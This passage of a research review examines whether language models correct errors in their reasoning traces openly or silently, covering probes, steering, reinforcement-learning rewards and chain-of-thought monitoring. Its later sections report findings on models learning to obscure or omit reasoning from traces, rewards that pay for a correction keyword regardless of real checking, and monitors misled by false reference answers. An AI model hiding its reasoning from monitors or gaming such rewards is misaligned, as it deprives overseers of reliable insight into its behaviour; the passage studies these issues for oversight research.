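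To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong traces on the same problem. The probe gave the wrong traces higher error scores on average in four models, but the difference was small in Qwen2.5-14B. In the R1-Distill model, the wrong traces scored slightly lower on average, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces. The signal therefore depends partly on the particular trace, at least in some models, and probably partly on how hard the problem is.

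They then tried to use the signal to improve the reasoning in four ways:

- **Steering.** They reduced the part of the activations that pointed in the probe's error direction. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered it by 6 points in the 3B model.
- **Selection.** They sampled 12 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. At least one of the 12 traces was right on 88% of the problems.
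- **Retrying.** Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking it to revise only the answers known to be wrong raised accuracy by 1 point.
- **Patching.** They copied activations from a right trace into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend of the two sets of activations reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 0%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates errors without affecting them. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion. Selection and retrying test whether the signal is useful, not whether it has any effect inside the model. Patching replaces much more than an error signal, because the copied activations also encode the numbers and words of another trace. The mismatch between those and the current text could explain the incoherent output.

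One result also conflicts with the claim that every method failed. Subtracting the error direction during the patching experiment raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The 7B percentages in that experiment all match fractions of 15, so the model may have been tested on only 15 problems and solved two more of them. That is too few problems to show whether subtracting the direction helps.

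### Steering Gemma's continuations

Like Phan and colleagues, Jia and Mu planted errors, but they used Gemma-2-9B, which has no reasoning training. They trained probes on activations from just before, at and just after the planted step. The best probe identified error propagation with 86.2% accuracy. Another identified silent bypass with 79.4% accuracy, about 12 points better than always guessing the more common category.

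These probes may partly detect the kind of question. Almost all of Gemma's GSM8K continuations were silent bypasses, so a probe could usually be right on them just by detecting a grade-school maths problem. The bypass probe matched human labels 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always answering "silent bypass". The probe beat that baseline by 21 points on MMLU, matched it on GSM8K and did worse on BIG-Bench Hard.

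Jia and Mu steered with the direction that best separated error propagation from other continuations, adding it at strengths from −10 to 10. None of the 726 steered silent bypasses turned into a wrong answer. About 94% of the propagating cases still ended in a wrong answer, the same as without steering. Random directions had equally little effect.

Using eight directions together changed the type of at most 14 of 57 propagating cases (24.6%). This was the best result from 66 combinations of method, number of directions and strength, so it probably overstates what the method would achieve in a new sample.

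### Why the results differ

The experiments steered different models with different vectors and measured different outcomes.

| | Phan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Jia and Mu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Planted | Natural | Planted |
| Source of the vector | Answers after silent recovery, minus ordinary answers | A probe for wrong traces | A probe for error propagation |
| Steered models | Reasoning models, 4B to 32B | Qwen2.5 models, 3B and 7B | Gemma-2-9B |
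| Outcome | Right answers after a planted error | Right answers to ordinary problems | Type of continuation |
| Best result | 77% to nearly 90% (Qwen3-4B) | 4-point gain | 24.6% of propagating cases changed |

The results largely agree where the measurements overlap. When Phan and colleagues added their vector on unedited MATH500 problems, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. Yuan and colleagues' result on the same question set was similarly modest. Phan and colleagues' models already solved at least 89% of those problems, so there was little room for a gain, but even on a harder 30-problem competition, no model gained more than one problem. The large effects appeared when the model had to recover from a planted mistake in arithmetic that it could do.

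The models' training may matter too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that Yuan and colleagues also found a readable signal in a reasoning model, but steered only two models, both instruction-tuned. A stronger error signal may be more useful to a model that has learned to check its work.

The strength of the change is another possible reason. Phan and colleagues added the full average difference between two kinds of run, so their change matched a difference that occurs naturally. Jia and Mu rescaled their direction to a length of 1 and multiplied it by at most 10. That could be a strong or weak change, depending on how large Gemma's activations usually are in that layer.

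Using an average difference instead of a probe does not by itself explain why Phan and colleagues succeeded. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on a model with only 3 million parameters that they trained from scratch on arithmetic puzzles. The model combines up to six numbers to reach a target and can return to an earlier position when it reaches a dead end. A program can determine exactly whether the target can still be reached from each position, so the labels do not depend on a judge.

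By the end of a trace, probes predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But steering with probe directions, average differences or vectors optimised to make right answers more likely did not consistently improve results. In the tests on attention heads, which move information between tokens, the optimised vectors corrected at most five of 256 answers and made three correct ones wrong, while the average difference corrected five and made four wrong.

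Researchers may also need to steer fewer parts of the network. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that many attention heads carry a readable correctness signal but only a few affect the answer. Its method steers only those few. Nwadike and colleagues had no success steering the heads where the signal was clearest, which are not necessarily the ones that influence the answer most.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

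Treating error detection and error correction as separate steps resolves much of the dispute. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found an internal signal that clearly affects detection. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on similar number puzzles until it ended every attempt with either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number. Adding a probe's direction to the activations could make the model write that it had found a solution when it had not, or the reverse.

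They also found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads attended to the target number when an attempt succeeded, and that disabling as few as three of them stopped the model from recognising a correct solution. Lee and colleagues found similar components in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The puzzle makes checking unusually easy, though, because the right result is in the question. A model that has written 60 / 4 = 16 has no such target to compare the answer with.

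Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured detection and correction separately. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions without a chain of thought, judged whether each answer was right and then answered again. Activations at the line break immediately after the first answer predicted which wrong answers the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best prediction from its stated confidence and other outward signs. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring these activations restored the model's ability to detect errors, which suggests that they play a causal role in detection.

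The model often detected an error without then finding the right answer. When it rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one 97% of the time, but only about 28% to 40% of the changed answers were right. The activations at the line break also predicted whether a new answer would be right (AUROC 0.61) much less well than whether the model would reject the old one. An internal signal can therefore cause a model to reconsider without making it much more accurate. That would explain why steering helps little on problems the model cannot solve, and more when the only obstacle is a simple planted mistake.

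### One mechanism or two?

The clearest evidence for separate components comes from simple addition. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and had them judge whether each was valid. The models relied on "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two results. The correct sum could be read from the activations only in higher layers, after this comparison.

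The check therefore failed when both numbers were wrong in the same way, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly classified only about 12% of the pairs containing such solutions, even though it could always complete the sum itself. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from a high layer into the first layers, its accuracy rose by about 81 percentage points. The model had the right result but did not normally use it for the check.

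This would also explain why GPT-4 recovered less often in Yee and colleagues' experiment when the wrong number appeared twice. The comparison is only suggestive, because the circuit was found in much smaller models doing a task with single-digit numbers.

It also shows how a model could recover silently without detecting an error. The model could calculate the right sum in its higher layers and write it down, even though the part that checks for errors does not detect the mistake. Explicit recovery would use the same calculation but also require the model to detect the error, so the two kinds of recovery would be less separate than two complete modes of reasoning.

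In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment, Gemma 3 27B changed 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed as correct, so a model can change an answer without saying that the old one was wrong.

Other evidence suggests that silent and explicit recovery share a signal. Phan and colleagues derived their vector from recoveries in which nothing marked the error, yet steering with it sometimes led to explicit corrections. In one example, the researchers planted the error 5 × 8 = 30 and appended "Wait" to extend the thinking. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B confirmed its wrong result without steering, but with the vector added it wrote that 5 × 8 is "actually 40, not 30". Counting how many of the extra recoveries were explicit would show whether this example is typical.

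The account with one signal and two thresholds predicts how the strength of the error signal differs between silent recovery, explicit recovery and propagation before the model writes any correction, but none of these experiments makes that comparison. Jia and Mu came closest with a probe that classified all three types correctly 75.3% of the time. But that was only 8 percentage points better than always guessing the most common type, and human annotators rejected most of the self-correction labels they checked. A cleaner test would measure the signal at the end of the planted step, before sampled continuations diverge, and compare it with how often the model then recovers and how often the text shows it.

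## Can training make models recover more often and more openly?

Training can make models recover from more errors. It is much less clear whether training makes them acknowledge those errors in their text, because most experiments have measured only whether the final answer is right. A warning in the prompt made Claude's recoveries easier to follow in Yee and colleagues' experiment, and steering made some reasoning models recover more often, but neither method changes the model itself.

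### What a reward for the right answer selects for

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several traces for each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives a trace with reward rᵢ the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the trace then gets the same advantage, as *Know When to Stop* (2026) explains.

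Suppose a model writes four continuations of a chain of thought that contains the error "60 / 4 = 16 sets". One recovers explicitly by writing "That is wrong: 60 / 4 is 15", one recovers silently without mentioning the error, and two give the wrong answer, $80. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, both recoveries get an advantage of +1 and both wrong answers get −1. The explicit recovery therefore gets no more credit than the silent one.

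GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as in the version that *ThinkTwice* (2026) sets out. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best the model can do is

P_new(trace) = P_old(trace) × exp(r / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Two traces with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio of explicit to silent recoveries stays the same. On MultiArith, Claude recovered from 69.2% of errors, but in only 2.8% of traces could a reader follow how. If training raised the total to 100% and kept the ratio fixed, the second figure would rise to just 4.0%.

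Without the penalty, the ratio can drift. Take the simplest case, in which training adjusts a separate score for each outcome. If p_E and p_S are the probabilities of explicit and silent recovery, and R is their sum, a small training step changes log(p_E / p_S) in proportion to

(1 − R)(p_E − p_S)

The kind of recovery that is already more common therefore pulls ahead, even though the reward treats both alike.

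Traces receive equal reward only if they reach the same answer. If writing out a correction makes the right answer more likely, traces with explicit recovery receive more reward on average, so training indirectly favours them. If the model can redo the calculation without comment, that benefit disappears, and a length penalty would favour leaving the correction unstated.

Earlier methods differed in whether they put the correction into the text. Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) pretrained models on mistakes followed by corrections. Shah and colleagues (2025) studied when self-correction appears during pretraining. SCoRe, a method by Kumar and colleagues (2024), used reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts over several turns. According to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), SCoRe does not train the model to signal or explain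 an error. The model can therefore be rewarded for a better second answer without saying what was wrong with the first. *ThinkTwice*, which trains solving and revising together, also rewards only correct answers to maths problems.

Rewarding revision for its own sake would be risky, because revising can also make right answers wrong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) prompted models to criticise and revise their answers, without extra training. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

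### Practising on flawed openings

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, trained Qwen3-4B on 500 competition maths problems. In some cases, the model had to continue a solution that began with a step containing one planted error. The planted errors included calculation errors, such as changed signs and dropped terms, and reasoning errors, such as misapplied rules. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

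The table compares the percentage of 100 test problems solved by the original model and four trained versions. One version was trained only on clean problems, and the others were also trained on calculation errors, reasoning errors or both.

| Version | Clean start | Flawed start |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31 | 20 |
| Clean problems only | 41 | 19 |
| Calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
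| Both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

The rise from 19% to 24% is only five more problems, though the abstract presents it as a substantial gain. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, and Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is too uncertain for strong conclusions. The evidence that clean training made the model more vulnerable than the original is a difference of one problem.

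Aravindan and Kejriwal measure robustness by dividing accuracy after a flawed start by accuracy after a clean one. By this measure, the original model scores 0.65, compared with 0.46 after clean training and 0.59 after training on both kinds of error. If the two sets of problems were equally hard, training on errors mostly prevented the loss of robustness that clean training would have caused, but it did not make the model more robust than it was at the start.

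The training was also very limited. The model wrote only two continuations per problem, and GRPO gets no training signal from a pair with equal rewards. At a success rate of 20%, the rewards would differ in only about 32% of pairs. Training also capped each continuation at 1,024 tokens. If the tests used the same cap, some wrong answers may have been unfinished solutions, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish sooner.

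Amjith and colleagues did not count explicit and silent recoveries separately. They also prompted the model to correct any errors it noticed, so even a rise in explicit recoveries would not have shown the effect of the reward alone.

They adapted the method from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used it to train models to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Half of these requests came with planted reasoning that favored the wrong response, and the reward depended only on the final response. When given a harmful request with flawed reasoning, an 8B model trained this way responded safely 98.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

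On requests with no planted reasoning, Peng and colleagues also found visible self-reflection in 74.2% of the trained models' responses, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. Rewarding only the response can therefore make the reasoning trace more open. This may be partly because a decision about whether to help someone depends on reasons that are natural to write down, while a model can correct 16 to 15 without explaining why.

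They did not count silent changes of direction, though one of their examples seems to contain one. The question was how to stop a computer program, and the planted reasoning was that the model should refuse. The trained model then suggested several ways to stop the program, but it never says in the printed excerpt that refusing was a mistake.

### Teaching a model to announce a mistake

Researchers can also include explicit recovery in the training examples. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) taught small models a command for going back to an earlier step and giving a reason. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, instead of reinforcement learning.

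The model first learned from correct solutions. It then explored problems on its own while a program called a validator checked each step against the rules. When the model reached a dead end, the software turned the failure into a training example that ended with the correct command to return to an earlier step, including that step's number and the validator's reason. After training, the model wrote these commands itself. The software then removed the failed steps from the model's context and, in the main Sudoku tests, replaced them with a short summary.

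The table compares the percentage of problems solved with and without these examples of failure.

| Task | Correct solutions only | With failures added |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a hidden graph | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65 | 82 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, expert | 48 | 66 |
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 29.4 | 50.4 |

The abstract gives the gain on Blocksworld as 13 points, but the detailed results show 21.

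The hidden graph is the clearest test of recovery. The model could see only the exits from its current position, so a legal move might turn out several moves later to have been a mistake. In 47.7% of its backtracks, the trained model returned to exactly the choice that had gone wrong.

On Blocksworld, explicit recovery accounted for only a minority of the gain. About 11% of the tasks that only the full method solved involved a successful backtrack, so the examples of failure probably also taught the model to choose better moves. The untrained model backtracked about 114 times per task but solved no tasks, which shows that backtracking helps little when the model can't find a better continuation.

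Beresnev and colleagues counted only explicit backtracks. In Sudoku, the format makes silent recovery almost impossible, because each step can only fill an empty cell. They also checked whether the model returned to the right step, but not whether the reason it gave was true.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* applies a similar idea to ordinary maths solutions. Each training example contains a wrong step and two continuations, one that signals the mistake and then gives the right step, and another that builds on the error. The training makes the model prefer the first. In one version, GPT-4o also adds an explanation of the mistake.

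With these explanations, accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 points on MATH and 0.9 points on GSM8K across seven models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged only 35.9% of its wrong steps after this training. After training with an earlier method, S²R, it flagged more of them (54.6%) but solved fewer MATH problems (48.7% against 51.7%). The researchers identified corrections by looking for the phrases used in training, so they did not count silent ones.

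A model's output can include a correction that gives the wrong reason for an error, which would mislead someone who read no further. In one problem, a custodian has five 8-hour days to clean 80 classrooms, a job that takes 20 hours. The trained model calculated that cleaning took up 250% of the working day, and attributed this to multiplying by 100. Its later text identified the actual mistake, which was dividing by the hours in one day instead of all five days, and corrected the answer to 50%.

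### Rewarding a reported correction

In *Think, Look, and Revise*, Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026) rewarded written self-correction when training models to answer questions about images. If the trace contains the word "re-examine", a right answer earns an extra point and a wrong answer loses one. The table applies this rule to the yogurt problem, with a base score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

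| Continuation | Answer only | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| $75, explicit recovery with "re-examine" | 1 | 2 |
| $75, silent recovery | 1 | 1 |
| $75, no error to correct, but includes "re-examine" | 1 | 2 |
| $80, without "re-examine" | 0 | 0 |
| $80, with "re-examine" | 0 | −1 |

This breaks the tie between explicit and silent recovery, but it rewards a word, whether or not the model corrected anything. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, and writing the word does not change p, the expected extra reward is

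p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive whenever p is above 50%. The reward therefore encourages the model to write "re-examine" when it is probably right. It discourages the model from writing it when the model is probably wrong, which is when a reader most needs a warning.

Cheng and colleagues may have limited this problem by first training the model on examples in which the word marked a real check. Their 3B model averaged 67.9% across the test sets, compared with 66.8% for an earlier method. They had also changed the training data and rewarded the model for locating objects accurately, so this comparison does not show how much the reward for self-correction contributed.

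*GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rewards reflection more broadly, based on behaviours such as checking and backtracking. *Features as Rewards* (2026) has a more precise rule for factual errors. Its grading instructions count a response as a correction only if the model acknowledges the mistake and gives a new value, so silently replacing 16 with 15 would not count.

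Methods that reward individual steps can accidentally favour silent recovery. To label a step, researchers may have a model continue from it many times and count how often the final answer is right. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step can then look right because the model later corrects it. The paper proposes using a language model to find explicit corrections and counting those continuations as failures for the original step.

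Suppose six of ten continuations from "60 / 4 = 16 sets" recover and reach $75, two explicitly and four silently. The original method scores the step at 60%, and the remedy lowers the score to 40%. If all six recoveries were silent, the score would stay at 60%. A model trained on these scores would therefore rate the wrong step higher when the recoveries from it are harder to notice.

### How training changes what a trace reveals

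Rewarding the text of a trace can also teach a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* advises against putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the trace, because it is hard to tell when a model has started doing this. A grader that deducts points for visible mistakes might teach a model to make fewer mistakes, or just to stop mentioning them.

Leaving the trace out of the reward does not fully solve this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to give safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too. Such traces can also make safe outputs more likely, so training reinforces them. Similarly, a reward for confident final answers could make a model less likely to admit in its trace that it made an error, though the paper studies bad behaviour and does not test this.

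Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two models during training that rewarded only accuracy and format. They mainly scored, from 0 to 1, how well another model could tell from a trace whether a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. With training on maths, the score rose by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, then fell by 0.04. More varied training data gave larger and more lasting gains. Better task performance did not reliably make the traces more revealing, which fits the argument that rewarding the answer does not directly select for openness.

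Training a model to write less can remove useful information from its traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. On difficult science questions, a judge's rating of the traces' completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training reversed 56% of that drop and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

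That further training rewards a trace for making its own output more predictable than other traces for the same question do. Apart from an adjustment for length, the reward is

log P(output | question, its own trace) − log [average of P(output | question, trace) over the group]

We can work out the effect on error recovery with invented probabilities. Suppose that after a trace that corrects "16 sets", the model has a 95% chance of answering $75 and a 5% chance of answering $80. After another trace that leaves the error in place, those chances are 30% and 70%.

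| Trace and answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Error corrected, answer $75 | +0.42 |
| Error left in place, answer $75 | −0.73 |
| Error left in place, answer $80 | +0.62 |

The reward discourages silent recovery, but it encourages error propagation even more than explicit recovery because it ignores whether the answer is right. Adding a large enough reward for right answers would give explicit recovery the highest total reward. Some of the same researchers had already combined the two kinds of reward, but they did so to stop models from hiding attempts to cheat on tasks. Anwar and colleagues likewise did not test recovery from planted errors.

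## What does silent recovery mean for people who check reasoning traces?

A silent recovery leaves a wrong step in the text, so the trace is a poor explanation of how the model reached its answer, though it may still help someone monitor the model for bad behaviour. A bigger practical problem is that automated checkers often miss a wrong step when the final answer is right.

### The case against the trace as an explanation

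Barez and colleagues say that silent correction fails their requirements of relevance, completeness and soundness. They suggest that models often have several internal routes to the same answer, so one can take over when another fails. A single written account can describe only one of those routes.

Many researchers still rely on traces. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace reflects the model's internal computation. The share was 40% among medical papers (14 of 35) and 38% among papers on autonomous systems (14 of 37).

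But they treat silent correction as less serious than a hidden bias:

| Failure | How a checker can find it | Value of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| A hint or bias determines the answer, and the trace gives other reasons | Change the prompt and compare the answers | Actively misleading |
| The model silently corrects an error | Read the steps and look for inconsistencies | Partially useful |
| The model uses a shortcut that the trace leaves out | Examine the activations | Incomplete, but not false |

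*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recommends that people keep using traces for monitoring, so it disagrees with the defenders of traces less than its title suggests.

### The case for the trace as a monitoring tool

When a model overrides an error without correcting it in the trace, the error can still mislead readers who rely on the trace. Someone who only wants to know what the yogurts cost can use the final answer, but someone who uses the trace to place the order will mistakenly buy 16 sets.

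The reply also fails if the reader wants to predict the model's behavior. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much a trace helps another model predict the first model's answer to a similar question. A trace that goes from 16 sets to $75 gives conflicting evidence about whether the model can divide 60 by 4. The paper measures monitorability separately, by whether a monitor that reads only the trace can detect that something influenced the answer.

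The strongest published defence of traces is about monitoring. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if following a hidden cue takes a calculation too long for one pass through the network, the model has to write some of it down, where a monitor can see it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on 11 models from six families and found that it generally held. On this view, a silent recovery shows only that the model can do something like 60 / 4 internally, and planning a complicated act of sabotage should take far more computation.

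This defence gets weaker as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in the trace. It adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's traces are less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Hints that change the answer

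Experiments with hints test for a different kind of omission, in which the trace does not mention something in the prompt that changed the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts whose example questions always had the right option in the same position. The models often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

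*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints that pointed to a wrong option. When a model switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. Traces did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

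Young also labelled the same cases with a second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other judges. The table shows the percentage of traces that acknowledged the hint according to each method.

| Source of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
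| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

As with silent recovery, the result depends heavily on the labelling rule. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could all have contributed to the difference.

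People who see only the final answer miss most of these acknowledgements. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers may also leave out the hint because they are short.

### Does one rate predict the other?

None of these experiments measured both silent recovery and hint acknowledgement in the same models, so there is no direct evidence that one rate predicts the other. The indirect evidence suggests that it would be a poor predictor.

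Models may be more likely to mention an influence if it looks harmful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The unstated influence in a silent recovery is more like a helpful hint, because it leads to the right answer. A model could therefore disclose nearly every harmful hint and still correct its own errors without comment.

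How often a model acknowledges one kind of hint does not reliably predict how often it acknowledges another. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of hints about the automatic grader but only 24.2% of those that cited an expert. These rates are even weaker evidence of how often a model acknowledges arithmetic errors.

The two rates could still be related if some models are more inclined than others to comment on anything odd in their input. Researchers could test this by giving the same models both hints and planted errors, and labelling all the traces by the same rule.

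Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue more generally that evidence about one property of a trace cannot replace evidence about another. In one of their case studies, a monitor correctly identified which answers an authority's hint had changed. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success did not show that the traces were faithful or even that the monitor needed them.

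### Jia and Mu's dilemma

Jia and Mu argue that monitoring is difficult on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, the answer often does not depend on the written steps, so an error in the trace causes a false alarm and a clean trace may hide a shortcut. On hard tasks, the model follows a wrong step, and a monitor has to intervene before the model commits to it.

The problem on hard tasks is less serious if the monitor can read the finished trace before anyone uses the answer. An error that leads to a wrong answer is the kind a monitor should catch. Timing matters more for an agent that acts while it reasons, because some of its actions may be irreversible.

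Suppose a checker rejected every answer that followed a planted wrong step. Based on Gemma's results, it would reject about 96 right answers for every four wrong ones on GSM8K, the easier benchmark, and about 59 for every 41 on BIG-Bench Hard. A wrong step is therefore weak evidence against the answer on easy questions and much stronger evidence on hard ones.

Jia and Mu tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but their results for easy tasks probably extend to larger models. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost little or no accuracy when Aravindan and Kejriwal planted wrong equations in grade-school problems. Reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters also recovered from almost all single wrong steps in competition problems they could solve, so a task that is hard for Gemma may be easy for them.

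For hard tasks and leading models, the best evidence comes from natural errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. They found an error in 107 solutions, and 83 of those (78%) ended in a wrong answer. They recorded the first error in each solution, which may not be the one that made the answer wrong, so 78% is not the rate at which errors propagate to the answer. But it does show that an error in a leading model's working can be a strong warning sign when the question is hard enough.

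### Right answers with errors in the working

The other 24 faulty solutions ended in the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by the role of the error and had eight monitor models check them, first without a reference answer and then with the correct one. The last two columns show the average rate at which the monitors flagged an error.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Without the answer | With the answer |
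|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an exploratory attempt, or explicitly repaired | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| A numerical or algebraic error that did not affect the answer | 7 | 57% | 55% |
| A substantive failure in the argument | 2 | 88% | 56% |

None of these categories clearly corresponds to silent recovery. The models explicitly repaired some of their errors, and others would not have changed the answer. In the two substantive cases, the models reached the right answer by luck. One question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about amplitude. Silent recovery of the kind seen in experiments with planted errors may therefore be rare in the solutions that leading models present to users.

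Silent recovery could be more common in models' raw reasoning than in the numbered steps Yeadon and colleagues asked for, which may be tidier than the text a model writes while working out the answer. Li and colleagues warn that when a company publishes a summary instead of the raw trace, the summary may leave out doubts, backtracking and self-corrections. A reader of the summary could then mistake an explicit recovery for a silent one, or see neither the error nor its correction.

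### Why the right answer misleads monitors

Giving the monitors the correct answer seemed to make them much better at their job. Yeadon and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is

½ × (share of faulty solutions flagged + share of sound solutions passed)

The average rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But flagging every solution with a wrong answer, without reading the reasoning, would score ½ × (83/107 + 1) = 0.888, even though it would miss all 24 faulty solutions with right answers.

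The monitors improved largely because of this kind of comparison. When they had the correct answer, they flagged 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 24 faulty solutions that ended in the right answer, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false reference answers. When a solution's own wrong answer was presented as correct, the share of faulty solutions the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact location of the first error without a reference answer. In 98 of those cases, the monitor passed the solution after seeing the false answer, compared with only two after seeing the true one. Even Claude Fable 5, the best monitor without a reference answer, went from flagging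 83% of these faulty solutions to 19%.

Conversely, the monitors flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often when given a wrong reference answer, and 83% of the new flags were for a step inside the reasoning. Wrong reference answers are a realistic risk, since Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

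Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in monitors of computer-security analyses. A jury of three OpenAI models was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its labels matched those of human reviewers for 42% of the analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across analyses by three models, the jury labelled only four of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

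### When the checking tool repairs the error

Formal proof can have this problem too. In autoformalisation, a model translates a written step into a language such as Lean, and another program tries to prove the result. The translator can make the same kind of silent correction as the model that wrote the trace.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took 12,784 steps from correct maths solutions and had GPT-5.2 make a false version of each. They ran both versions through eight translation systems. If the translation of a false step could be proved, the system had probably corrected the step instead of translating it:

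silent correction rate = false steps with provable translations / all false steps

In one example, a step depended on the equation 3ˣ = 5, and an edit made the step false by changing another number in it from 45 to 51. The translator Kimina treated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the false version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

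All four specialised translators silently corrected many false steps. Goedel was the best at translating correct steps, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections much less often. They are also far larger than the specialised translators, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the difference may not come only from specialised training.

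If a translator turned "60 / 4 = 16" into "60 / 4 = 15", the proving program would certify the step that the model got wrong. The measured rates probably understate this problem, because the program sometimes fails to prove a true statement.

### What a checker can do
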